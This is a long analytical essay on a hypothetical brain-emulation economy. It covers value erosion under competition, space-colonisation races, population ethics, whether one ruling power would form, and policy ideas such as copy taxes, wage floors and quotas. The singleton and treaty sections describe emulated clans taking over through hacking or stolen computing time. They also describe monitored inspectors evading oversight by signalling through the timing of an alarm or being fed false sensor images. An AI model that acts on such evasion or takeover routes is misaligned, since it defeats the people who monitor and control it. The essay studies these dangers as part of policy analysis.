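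Hanson also used Alexander as an example. Alexander worked full time as a psychiatrist and wrote long essays in his spare time, and Hanson doubted that drugs to stop his mind from wandering would make him more productive. He argued that many copies of Alexander, largely unchanged, would be in demand in an emulation economy. People already admire workaholics, so Hanson found it hard to believe they would see no value in emulations who worked as hard.

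Hanson denies that the activities people value generally cost more than they earn, at least in the early emulation era, but he offered no assurance about the long term. A commenter under his post explained why the long term might be different. If researchers made one emulation that did the same work with 10% less processing power, its copies could take over an industry, and the researchers could become very rich by charging those copies 5% of their wages. Many teams would therefore look for parts of the mind they could remove without hurting its work. Hanson's evidence about today's workers can't show how much of the mind would survive years of such research.

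Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, defends competition on a larger scale. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the rest. An organism with limited energy can't be good at everything, so species specialise. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it, which reduces its advantage. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*.

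Millidge traces human values to similar pressures. Affection and friendship help people cooperate, curiosity and play help them learn, and anger deters cheating. Societies developed the ideas of justice and honour to keep large groups cooperating. He argues that creatures like us could not have evolved if harsh competition always destroyed values.

Human values evolved under competition, which is good evidence that competition can produce values like ours but weaker evidence that it would preserve them under new conditions. Assadi compares digital minds to whales, whose ancestors lost their feet after moving to the sea, and suggests that digital minds might also lose whatever no longer helps them. Diversity isn't enough to preserve values either, since plankton are diverse but presumably don't value anything.

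Millidge lists the conditions that he thinks produced human values, and an emulation economy would meet only some of them. Agents need roughly equal power, gains from trade, good communication, and memories of how others behaved. They must also be able to cheat, because many human values exist to discourage cheating. And they must be too limited to calculate exactly when to cheat, or they wouldn't need simple rules such as "don't steal". Emulated lawyers would be about as limited as human ones. But a copy that ends after an hour never meets anyone twice, so it would have to rely on its clan's reputation. If inspectors could read an emulation's software to see whether it planned to cheat, employers would have less need for workers with a sense of honour.

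Inspection might also remove a use for art and humour. Animals and people often show their quality through displays that are hard to fake, such as a peacock's tail or a witty conversation. Bostrom doubted that emulations would keep music and jokes for this purpose, since many displays exist to attract mates and emulations reproduce by copying. An auditor could also examine a mind directly and vouch for its abilities using fewer resources than a performance would, just as lenders today look at bank statements instead of expensive watches. And some displays aren't worth preserving, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great amounts of their own wealth.

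Which human traits survive competition may depend on how well employers can inspect and alter minds. If employers can do little more than choose whom to copy, workers will probably keep most of their human traits, because the useful ones are hard to separate from the useless ones. Better tools would let employers keep the curiosity that helps a worker find errors in contracts while removing curiosity about philosophy.

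The slower kinds of selection would also have little time to erode human values, because they would hardly have begun by the end of Hanson's short emulation era. But the choice of the first templates could change the population's values immediately.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Space colonization could give competition the time and resources to finish eroding human values. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled colonists who travel between "oases", such as stars. At each oasis they gather resources, build "seeds" and launch them towards other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty star system, so the first colonists to arrive can claim it.

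If colonists vary enough and spread for long enough, the frontier will consist of those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. Anyone who stops to enjoy a star system falls behind. The model doesn't depend on colonists being greedy by nature, because the greedy ones will be in front whatever the others are like.

Such a frontier would be extremely wasteful. On average, only one of all the seeds launched from an oasis survives to settle another, so the enormous growth at each oasis goes to replace the seeds lost on the way. Colonists would therefore devote a lot of resources to making seeds tougher. If each unit of distance destroys the same fraction of the seeds still flying, the number needed for one survivor rises exponentially with distance. Doubling a seed's toughness then reduces the number needed to its square root, so a million seeds that are twice as tough, or a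 thousand that are four times as tough, would do as well as a trillion ordinary seeds.

Hanson's model also predicts large quiet regions behind the frontier, with vast unused resources and a few stragglers hurrying to catch up. Much of the loss would occur because nobody stayed to use those resources.

There may be only a limited period in which anyone could prevent competition from eroding human values. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, wrote that our descendants' behaviour would depend on how well they coordinated during a crucial era. *Biting Evolution Bullets*, a later post on his blog, says this era begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the home economy is growing quickly, later, richer fleets can overtake colonists who break the rules. Once growth at home slows and enough varied colonists are moving away fast enough, threats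 from home no longer work.

### Competing now and spending later

Carl Shulman, who had warned about superorganisms, thought that competition need not destroy what people value. In *Spreading happiness to the stars* (2012), he imagined two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can copy the Locusts' strategy until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then use their resources to create good lives.

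The Eudaimonians' plan to create happy lives later would barely slow them. Each probe would already carry a huge store of data for navigation and manufacturing, and the instructions for creating those lives might add one part in a billion to it. Since data is a small part of a probe, Shulman estimated that this might slow travel by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall about a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than the differences that chance would cause.

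The expansion of the universe puts all but the galaxies within some billions of light years out of reach, so the race would end long before so small a handicap let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. If the race never ended, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind after a trillion trillion light years, and the Locusts could surround them. Shulman also expected digital minds to preserve their goals much better than animals preserve their genes, because they can compare copies and correct errors. An even split of the accessible universe could then be half as good as having the Eudaimonians take all of it.

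This *patience argument* accepts that good lives use more resources than they bring in, but holds that they can wait until the competition is over. Hanson partly agreed in a comment under Shulman's post. He wrote that patient colonists who made up a large part of the early frontier could end up with a large part of the remaining resources, but that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience.

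Emulations are closer to the human than to the probe. The lawyer might give up the piano for 1,000 subjective years to buy a longer retirement, then find that she no longer cared about music. It could help to save a snapshot of herself now, let her copies earn the money, and have them restore the snapshot to spend it. But after centuries of work, the copies would have to keep their promise to give their savings to someone who was now a stranger to them, and whose love of music they might no longer share.

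The idea that good agents can copy whatever works for bad ones has a more general form, which Paul Christiano called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”*, explains it with the example of a utilitarian competing against an agent that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way and behave differently only when they spend them.

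Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. A Locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The utilitarian and the paperclip maker won't do that, because both want resources left to use. He distinguishes this problem from ordinary arms races, in which all sides would prefer to spend less and could gain from agreeing to do so. Locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to burn resources to expand. Shulman would reply that extreme burning gains very little speed, but whether he is right depends on engineering that nobody can test yet.

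Good agents could also be at a disadvantage in more ordinary competition. Carlsmith mentions that they might refuse to lie or steal, have to protect fragile biological humans, and spend money to keep their values from changing. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering that a decent agent would refuse to cause. If the Eudaimonians' best chance of winning the race is to run a billion miserable workers, they can't compete first and act on their values later, because winning that way would already violate those values.

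Carlsmith thinks a world of Locusts could still have some value. The Locusts would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and any mind that can model the world and itself may be conscious. There might also be varied ecosystems and some cooperation. He is less hopeful about pleasure and kindness to the weak, and concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition.

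### Poor but willing

If emulations stayed conscious and recognisably human but earned barely enough to run, they would still escape several miseries of human poverty, according to Alexander's summary of Hanson on Slate Star Codex. They would not go hungry, their virtual homes would have no dirt or cockroaches, and petty crime would almost disappear. Their poverty would mostly be a shortage of free time. Whether their lives would be good depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether they want to live, whether they are happy, and whether they still value what we value.

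People often want to go on living through long periods of unhappiness, for the sake of a child or because they fear death. Some who would never end their own lives would still hesitate to create another person to live the same life. Selection would make willingness to live an especially poor sign of happiness, because lenders would look for minds that value life even when it is hard. An emulation with a strong drive to survive and a low mood would meet that requirement as long as its mood didn't harm its work.

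The original's consent is even weaker evidence of how its copies feel, because an egoist might not care what happens to them. According to a comment in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, plenty of such people probably exist already, so employers would hardly need to search for people willing to have low-paid copies.

An emulation might also be happy and want to live but have lost most human values. If an employer adjusted the lawyer until she delighted in every correct clause and had no interest in anything else, she could truthfully report a wonderful life. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters would consider this a success, but Bostrom would consider it a loss because she no longer cares about music, friends or jokes.

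Philosophers who agree about how each emulation feels can still disagree about whether emulations make the world better. The *total view* adds up the welfare of everyone who exists, so more lives worth living make the world better, while the *average view* divides that sum by the number of people. *For The People Who Are Still Alive* suggests a third standard. Its writer is unmoved by the thought of having more future selves, but wants the largest possible proportion of them to flourish.

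The table compares the three standards on an invented scale, where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Today's eight billion people all score 80.

| World | Total welfare | Average | Share of lives above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight billion humans | 640 billion | 80 | 100% |
| The same humans and a trillion emulations at 5 | 5,640 billion | 5.6 | 100% |
| The same humans and a trillion emulations at −1, who all want to live | −360 billion | −0.4 | 0.8% |

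On the total view, adding emulations who score 5 makes the world almost nine times better. On the average view, it makes the world far worse, even though no human is worse off. If the emulations score −1 instead, the world is worse on both views. With a trillion emulations, a few points on the scale decide whether the total view favours creating them, so it matters a great deal whether emulations who are willing to work are also happy.

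Low running costs make the total view even more favourable to emulations with good lives, because the same resources support many more of them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that mass-produced digital minds could collectively gain vast benefits, which might give them stronger claims to resources than any human has. Short-lived copies create a different problem for the average view. If a copy that works for one hour counts as a whole life, such copies could easily outnumber everyone else, and their mood during that hour would largely determine the average. Averaging over hours of experience instead would give each copy very little weight.

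Hanson judges the emulation world favourably by asking whether emulations would want to live. The total view supports his verdict if emulations are right about their own welfare. Critics who accept his forecast can still reject his verdict because they doubt that such emulations would be happy, care about average rather than total welfare, or want human values to last.

### What our ancestors would have thought

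Hanson replies to the last group that every era's values would have shocked the people before it. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson expects emulations' lives to differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers', or farmers' from foragers'. Farmers might have been horrified by our sexual freedom and lack of religion, but few people today see that as a reason to go back. Our horror at an eighteen-hour working day might be just as parochial.

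Alexander thinks that people who welcome whatever values the future brings usually imagine slightly more progressive versions of their own. He recalls a science fiction story about a rich, peaceful civilisation in which rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for imagining it. Alexander thinks a person who approves of future values only when they resemble her own isn't accepting change, so a test of her acceptance should use values that repel her. He credits Hanson with describing a future that has such values.

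The comparison with our ancestors shows that disgust is an unreliable guide, because each generation feels it about changes that the next considers improvements. But the later generation judges those changes by the values it ended up with, so its approval doesn't prove that they were improvements. Alexander can therefore still defend his current values, and Hanson doesn't claim otherwise. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson writes that if people study the details and still want to disown such descendants, he "cannot confidently say" they are wrong.

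His advice to look at the new era through its residents' eyes also works only if those residents are conscious. It can correct a prejudice against hard-working emulations who enjoy their lives, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's outsourced minds or Alexander's automated firms, because they would have no point of view to take.

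## One ruling power or many

If competition between independent groups wears away human values, a single power that sets the rules for everyone could stop it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and the division of land. In a *multipolar order*, such as the present world, several independent powers compete and none can control the rest.

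A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine or even a moral code. Suppose, for example, that a group of clans will trade only with clans that keep no slaves. Once the group accounts for 90% of all trade, a slaveholding clan is shut out of most of the market, so it has a strong reason to free its slaves and join. Bostrom would count such a code as a singleton if everyone adopted it and it was detailed enough to coordinate the whole world. A government of the entire Earth would not count if independent space colonies were within reach.

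A singleton can also contain many different minds with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. *Singleton and programming*, an early mailing-list message apparently by Bostrom, explains that the idea is more about avoiding global waste than about unity of mind.

### What a head start is worth

An emulation economy could produce a singleton if one country got there first and grew too large for the others to resist. Suppose two countries start at the same size and follow the same path, but one is some time ahead. The leader is then larger by a factor of

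2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Lead | Economy doubles every 15 years | Every 1.2 years | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.1% larger | 1% larger | 17% larger |
| 1 month | 0.4% larger | 5% larger | 2 times as large |
| 3 months | 1% larger | 16% larger | 8 times as large |
| 1 year | 5% larger | 78% larger | 4,096 times as large |

At today's growth rate, being a year behind makes little difference to a country. If its rival's economy doubles every month, a country a year behind could be outspent 4,000 to one, and the ratio doesn't shrink when the second country starts doubling monthly too. Even a country that produced 1% of the world's output would match all the others combined in under seven months if it doubled monthly while they kept growing at the old rate.

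A lead also gives the leader time to think. The United States was four years ahead of the next country in the race for the nuclear bomb. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon pointed out that a similar lead would give emulations running at 1,000 times human speed 4,000 subjective years. She hoped they would use the time to design careful safety measures, but they could also use it to design weapons or plan a conquest. She warned that a single clan might take over, either by growing rich or by hacking.

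The extra thinking time depends on having plenty of fast hardware when emulation arrives. Salamon thinks models of brain cells are the most likely bottleneck, so hardware may well be cheap by then. The first country to finish the models could then run a large, fast population of emulations almost at once.

### Police and soldiers from one template

A dictator needs thousands of officers to carry out his orders, and some of them may refuse to fire on a crowd. Copying could remove this obstacle. Shulman suggests that a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of one tested mind, and reset them regularly to keep them loyal, as in a superorganism. There might be one police copy for each of the other residents. Such a force could protect a liberal constitution or enforce a permanent tyranny, depending on who chose the mind to copy.

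Watching everyone this closely would take half the country's hardware if each police copy ran at the same speed as the resident it watched. If this halved the country's growth rate, an equal rival with few police would soon outgrow it, just as such a rival would outgrow a country that banned superorganisms. A country could sustain this much policing only after it had dealt with its rivals. If the police instead made spot checks, watching each resident for one hour in ten, they would need only a tenth as much hardware as the residents.

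A government could also protect itself against a bad choice of template by using several. Suppose each template independently has a 5% chance of hidden disloyalty. With one template, there is a 5% chance that the whole force will turn on the government. With five templates in equal numbers, the chance that most of the force will turn falls to about 0.1%. But the chance that at least one-fifth of it will turn rises to 23%, so the government would have to be able to survive a partial mutiny.

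### A treaty with joint inspectors

Countries that could not conquer one another might still form a singleton by agreement. Shulman imagines two states that don't trust each other, each run by copies of a different template. Both would like to restrict a dangerous technology, but each expects the other to cheat. He proposes inspections that work roughly as follows:

1. Each state puts copies of its own trusted template into every inspection team.
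2. The team runs inside a program whose code anyone can read. The program protects the inspectors from tampering, and all of them can check what its cameras and other sensors show.
3. The team observes and tests everyone in both states for violations of the treaty.
4. Each inspector has a separate way to raise the alarm, so the others can't silence it.
5. All messages are public and short, which makes it hard to hide a code in them.
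6. Operators regularly restore the inspectors to saved states, which erases whatever they have seen.

The last two steps deal with an old problem in arms control, which is that an inspector who can look everywhere also learns where to aim missiles. A state can let an emulated inspector into a secret base at much less risk if the inspector can send only a brief public message before losing its memories. Shulman thinks many states could join the same system, which would then amount to a singleton even though no member had to trust another's inspectors.

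One weakness of the plan is that even short messages can carry secrets if the sender chooses when to send them. An alarm that could come at any of 1,000 moments can convey a three-digit number, which might encode the location of a base. Fixed reporting times would prevent this, but if reports went out once an hour, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could have six subjective weeks to exploit a violation before anyone outside heard of it.

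Erasing the inspectors' memories would also make gradual cheating hard to detect. An inspector who starts afresh each week won't notice that a factory has grown by 5% since the last visit. The team could keep records inside the sealed program, but those records would be worth stealing. If the host controls the hardware the inspectors run on, it could also try to feed them false images of a factory that follows the rules, much as a thief might imitate a stolen worker's office.

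A hidden site is most dangerous when a treaty slows everyone else down. If the members agree to let their economies double only once a year, a secret site that starts with 0.1% of world output and doubles every month would overtake the rest of the world in about 11 months. The site would probably be hard to hide for that long because it would need so much energy and hardware. But if inspectors found it late, the members would have to decide whether to attack an opponent nearly as strong as they were.

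They would also have to agree on the treaty. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses how a world of many powers might unite by treaty after advanced machine minds arrive. Bostrom expects monitoring and enforcement to become cheaper, but sees bargaining as a possible obstacle. A power that could publicly bind itself might vow to reject any deal that gave it less than 99% of the gains. If others had already bound themselves to refuse unfair offers, there would be no deal, and perhaps a war. He still thinks a singleton might form by treaty almost immediately.

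### Why there might still be many powers

The leader might fail to keep its methods secret. Copying makes secrets harder to keep, because a spy who steals a snapshot of the chief engineer gets everything she knows. If a rival stole a snapshot after two months and could immediately start doubling monthly, the leader would be only four times as large as the rival.

Fast minds would also have to keep the secret for far longer in subjective time. Suppose the group keeping the secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in each subjective year. At 1,000 times human speed, the chance of a leak is 8% in a calendar month and 63% in a calendar year. Frequent resets might reduce the risk, but researchers who kept losing their experience would make slow progress. Similarly, to stay united for ten calendar years, a conquering power would have to survive 10,000 subjective years of quarrels over succession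 and policy.

Rivals could share in the leader's growth through trade and investment. Suppose foreigners owned a tenth of the leader's economy before it began to double every month. After a year, the leader's own citizens would be about nine times as rich as the foreigners, compared with 4,096 times if the foreigners had owned nothing there. This would work only if the leader continued to honour their shares. Even then, shareholders couldn't use a foreign company's factories to defend their own country.

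In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that large groups of copies would stay united. These doubts apply most strongly to a single group that runs civilisation. A reader commented that loyalty within each superorganism would not make the superorganisms loyal to one another.

Hanson had debated a related question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that published Shulman's paper. By Hanson's account, the institute expected someone to design a mind that would quickly improve itself from very stupid to extremely clever and then rule the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements by many teams that would buy and copy one another's work. Emulations fit Yudkowsky's scenario rather badly because they would begin at human ability, and because the brain, which Salamon compares to tangled computer code, was not designed for easy improvement.

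However, Salamon argues that an emulation economy would not be a stable end state, because emulated researchers could design artificial intelligence faster than humans could. The arrival of that AI would be another chance for one group to pull ahead. *Superintelligence* calls such a later change a second transition and suggests that it could produce a singleton even if the first transition did not. Evidence that emulations would spread among many powers therefore only weakly supports the conclusion that many powers would last.

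Nuclear weapons let a poorer country resist a much richer one. Luisa Rodriguez's write-up of a podcast quotes Nikita Lalwani on the importance of second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. While both sides have it, striking first is suicidal. The United States can't dictate to Russia on matters Russia cares about enough, because Russia can threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war.

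Deterrence might work especially well against an emulation economy. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that if emulations lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson predicts, a few large bombs could kill the entire population. Even a country with 4,000 times its rival's output would then have a good reason to leave the rival alone. Stored snapshots might save its people, but it would still lose the hardware that made it powerful.

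### War during the transition

If a deterrent survives, the leader also has a reason to look for a way around it, and its rivals know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, argues that a state that can't keep pace may attack the leader's project before it is finished. The argument applies equally well to emulations because it depends only on the expectation that the winner will have a decisive military advantage.

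An economy that doubled every month would leave little time to negotiate. Suppose two equal powers each have a chance of winning a war equal to their share of the two economies combined, and only one of them has emulations. The power without them has a 50% chance of winning if it attacks today, 33% after a month, 11% after three months and 0.02% after a year. If it expects the leader to conquer it eventually, it should attack immediately. The leader can promise to behave well, but the promise is hard to believe because nobody could enforce it a year later. Handing over the technology now would be more convincing, but the leader would give up its advantage.

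Human commanders might also be unable to follow a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and make them unsure who was stronger. In an emulation economy, a human president would think far too slowly to respond to an enemy's emulated planners. She could hand the decision to her fast emulated generals, but she would have almost no chance to correct a mistake.

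*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that the danger depends heavily on computer security. Emulation appears comparatively safe if owners can effectively enforce their property rights in computing time, but its arrival is more likely to upset the balance between states if computing time is easy to steal.

Theft matters because it is faster than building. Suppose a clan has 10,000 of the world's ten billion machines. If it doubles its hardware every month by building more, it needs about 20 months to reach ten billion. If every copy can break into one more machine each hour and start another copy there, the clan needs about 20 hours. A large economic lead would be no protection in such a world, since the leader's machines would be the best ones to steal. If attackers almost always beat defenders, the thief might soon lose the machines too, and the result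 could be a series of short-lived conquests instead of a stable singleton.

Eckersley and Sandberg think that publishing emulation technology makes it safer if emulations' computers can be kept secure, but that openness might be more dangerous if those computers are deeply insecure. They tentatively favour open research and free software. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. With slow hardware, a leader would not get 4,000 subjective years of planning or a huge population in its first week.

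Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. This might create a larger initial population of emulations, perhaps because many scans would be waiting when the models were ready. They are less sure of this point, which depends more on the scenario.

### Locked-in values or eroded ones

A singleton could prevent arms races, wasteful space colonisation and the erosion of values, but Bostrom notes that it would also remove checks on bad government. When a country adopts a disastrous policy today, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake or invade it, and its reformers can point to better examples abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

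A singleton could entrench moral errors even if its founders meant well. Suppose a government in 1850 had staffed its police force with copies of its most upright officer and restored them every week to prevent drift. They would still be enforcing the morals of 1850. Restoring the copies keeps them loyal, but it also keeps them from learning that their laws are wrong, unless somebody else has the authority to update the template. A singleton could avoid this by giving its citizens that authority, or by maintaining different societies inside it, as Bostrom suggests. But the more freedom it allowed, the harder it would be to prevent rivals from emerging.

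Many independent powers could still correct one another from outside, but all of them would be exposed to competition. Bostrom points out that a country that protected music at its own expense might stop as soon as it saw that rivals would outgrow it. The damage could therefore begin long before anyone lost a war or went bankrupt.

Suppose a good singleton would preserve all of what people value, a bad one nothing, and a competitive world 30%. A singleton is then the better bet only if it has more than a 30% chance of being good. This calculation assumes the choice is final, but a multipolar world can still unite later, while a singleton may never break up. That difference favours waiting if competition erodes value slowly. The case for waiting is weaker if every year brings a serious risk of war, or if colonists are about to spread beyond anyone's control. Shulman thought that emulations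 capable of forming a singleton would probably try to do so before that happened.

He judged that superorganisms would make a singleton with bad values more likely and endless competition less likely. His advice to choose the first emulations for their good character makes sense in either case, since their copies might staff the single government or most of the competing ones.

### What would decide the number of powers

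Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. He points to a long trend from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. Better surveillance and lie detection could help a singleton form, though cryptography might make central control harder. The trend has not always held, however. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding and now has 193, largely because empires broke up.

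For the emulation era itself, the likelihood depends on how long a leader can stay ahead and how large an advantage it needs to disarm its rivals. If it needs to be k times as large as they are, and the economy doubles every D months, it must stay ahead for

D × log₂(k) months

If a tenfold advantage were enough for one power to rule, a power whose economy doubled every month would need a lead of 3.3 months. With a doubling time of 1.2 years, close to what *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated for today's production methods, it would need a lead of four years. The United States had the nuclear bomb about four years before the Soviet Union and did not use that lead to disarm it.

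Hanson's forecast of monthly doubling therefore makes his expectation of many powers harder to defend. Rivals would have to copy the leader's methods within a few weeks, or have weapons that even a far larger economy could not neutralise. If growth were slower, ordinary leaks and trade would have time to keep the powers roughly level. The value of k depends mostly on the balance between attack and defence. It could be close to one if a single undetected break-in gave the attacker control of a rival's computers. If every power had hidden missiles and well-protected machines, no realistic lead might be enough, and a singleton could form only by agreement.

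## Proposals to limit the race to the bottom

Individual countries could try to soften the effects of competition without a world government. They might compensate human workers who lose their wages, or raise the pay of emulations who earn barely enough to run, though compensating the humans looks much cheaper.

### A tax on copies

In his 1994 essay, Hanson advised that if politicians felt forced to act, they should tax emulations and their copies rather than forbid them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He expected total wealth to grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than without emulations.

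In the invented economy used earlier to explain wages, copying cuts pay from $100,000 to $5,000 a year, so a million human workers each lose $95,000. But nearly 1.8 billion emulations would then be working, and a tax of about $55 a year on each would replace all the lost pay. The tax would lead employers to use 2.7% fewer workers, and output would fall by 1.6%.

Hanson conceded in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. An emulation living on $5,000 would pay a human receiving $95,000. In the example, though, emulations don't bear the cost. They already earn only what it takes to run them, so the tax makes copying stop slightly sooner, which raises the wage by $55. Capital owners lose about $97 billion a year, close to the $96 billion that the tax raises. The tax also prevents the creation of 48 million emulations,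 who could be counted as losers too.

The tax would have to depend on running time, not on the number of copies. A $55 charge would be trivial for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, whose hardware costs $5 million a year, but it would far exceed the 57 cents needed to run a human-speed copy for an hour. Tax collectors would need to know which computers were running minds, and for how long. They would also need to decide who had lost out. Hanson doubted that governments would manage this well, since they have often failed to find deals that benefit everyone.

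### A wage floor

Raising emulations' own pay requires a much larger intervention. If a government doubles the yearly cost of a worker from $5,000 to $10,000, through either a $5,000 tax or a $10,000 minimum wage, and other capital stays fixed, the number of workers falls to 2^(−2.5), or about 18%, of its previous level. Output falls to 2^(−1.5), or about 35%.

| | No rule | $5,000 tax | $10,000 wage floor |
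|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1.79 billion | 316 million | 316 million |
| Output | $14.9 trillion | $5.3 trillion | $5.3 trillion |
| Capital owners' income | $6.0 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Tax revenue | None | $1.6 trillion | None |
| Left to each emulation after running costs | Nothing | Nothing | $5,000 |

Only the wage floor leaves the extra $5,000 with the worker. It also creates a queue for jobs, because many more minds would accept $10,000 than employers want to hire. An employer could take advantage of this by paying the legal wage and charging the worker $9,500 in rent for a machine worth $5,000, so labour inspectors would have to check rents and loans as well as pay.

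A more serious worry is that the wage floor would encourage slavery. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines emulations who cost $10 a year to create but earn $100. Criminals would then be tempted to copy people onto hidden computers and torture them into working. He cites Paul Krugman's account of how serfdom grew in 16th-century Russia, when newly conquered land made labour scarce and would otherwise have raised wages. Hanson would let wages fall until enslaving emulations brings little profit.

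The comparison with Russian serfdom is weaker than it looks. Landowners who gained from serfdom belonged to the ruling class and could openly restrict peasants' movement, whereas anyone who illegally enslaved emulations would have to hide both the workers and the source of their output. Most human employees earn far more than subsistence, yet their employers don't enslave them. The danger would be greater for emulations because they are much easier to steal. A $5,000 tax would tempt employers to hide workers as much as a wage floor that raised the cost of a legal worker by the same amount.

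### Quotas and endowments

To explain why limits on copying might be fair, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably restrict its use, because a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt the welfare system. Governments might issue a fixed number of permits, or require parents to post a bond to cover each child's needs. If such rules would be acceptable for humans who could reproduce that quickly, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

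A quota of 316 million workers would have the same effect on output as the tax or the wage floor in the table. Each permit would be worth $5,000 a year, and who received that money would depend on the ownership rules. The quota would work like a tax if the government auctioned permits every year, and more like a wage floor if every emulation owned its permit for life and could not sell it. If the government gave the permits to established clans, those clans would become rich.

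A limit on the total number of emulated workers would not stop selection, because the most productive clans could buy most of the permits. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson argued that a government that wanted to prevent selection would also have to severely limit the number of copies of each person. With a maximum of 1,000 copies each, for example, a workforce of 316 million would need at least 316,000 originals, many of them less productive than the thousand or so people employers would otherwise choose.

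Requiring an endowment for each new copy would protect her if she lost her job. At 5% annual interest, $100,000 would cover her running costs of $5,000 a year indefinitely. If savings doubled every month, $417 would be enough, so the rule would cost very little when growth was fastest. Hardware companies could enforce it by refusing to load a new mind until someone had deposited the money.

Debt could easily undo this protection. Hanson expected many copies to start life in debt, and a copy who received $100,000 but also owed her creator $100,000 would have nothing. If such debts were banned, most investors would have no reason to pay for copies, and the remaining buyers would mainly be people who wanted copies for reasons other than profit. Returning the bond to the creator when the copy died would be worse, since the creator would then profit from her death.

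### When another country has no such rule

Suppose two countries have equal capital, and only one doubles the cost of a worker. The other would produce 2.8 times as much and its investors would earn 2.8 times the return, so capital would move there if it could.

The gap would widen even if capital did not move between countries. If owners in both countries reinvest the same share of their income and the unregulated economy doubles every month, the regulated one doubles every 2.8 months. After a year, the unregulated country produces about 600 times as much. If the regulated country had used a tax and reinvested all the revenue, the unregulated country would produce about 70 times as much, but the displaced workers would receive nothing. With the $55 tax, the other country's output would be only about 16% larger after a year.

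The blog post *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild* reproduces Hanson's answers to readers on Reddit. He expected most places to proceed slowly, with commissions, reports and small trials, while a few let emulations do as they liked, perhaps through neglect. Those few would come to dominate the world economy, and their emulations might retaliate against places that had tried to hold them back. The calculation supports his view for large restrictions in a fast-growing economy, but not for every restriction. A country could probably keep the small tax for a while, especially if its neighbours adopted it too.

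### Could democracies restrain copying, and should they?

The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, and Hanson's objection to that description led to the published debate. Hughes wanted a basic income, control over emulations' reproduction, and strong regulation to slow any economy that began to double every few weeks. He suggested a maximum working week of 50 hours, a ban on drugs or chips that made workers loyal, and a rule that emulations spend at least 30% of their processing time on themselves.

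The 30% rule could outlaw the method that Hanson expects to supply most of the economy's work, because a copy that starts rested, works for an hour and ends would not comply. An emulation that works 12 hours a day might already comply, depending on whether sleep counts.

Hughes accepted that people would break such laws, but thought this was a reason to improve enforcement. He said he drove above the speed limit every day and had received two tickets in ten years. If cars reported their own speed, the public could decide whether it wanted strict enforcement, a higher limit or more fines. Similarly, better technology might make labour laws cheap to enforce.

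Hanson answered with the example of John Smith, an imaginary businessman who needs 10,000 workers. Hardware costs $1 a year per worker, but the legal wage is $100, so hiring openly would cost him $1 million a year. Secretly running copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and his copies wouldn't report him. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product requires. Enforcing the wage would also mean preventing other countries from setting up "free wage zones". Hughes agreed that this would require global governance.

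In Hanson's example, John secretly employs 10,000 emulated workers at $1 a year each instead of the legal wage of $100, which saves him $990,000 a year. If he had a 1% chance of being caught each year, the fine would have to exceed $99 million to make hiding them unprofitable. With a legal wage of $10, he would save only $90,000, and the fine would only have to exceed $9 million. Hanson guessed that regulation could not keep wages above about ten times their unregulated level. The example depends on hardware being extremely cheap. At $5,000 a year per worker, John would have to conceal equipment and electricity costing $50 million a year.

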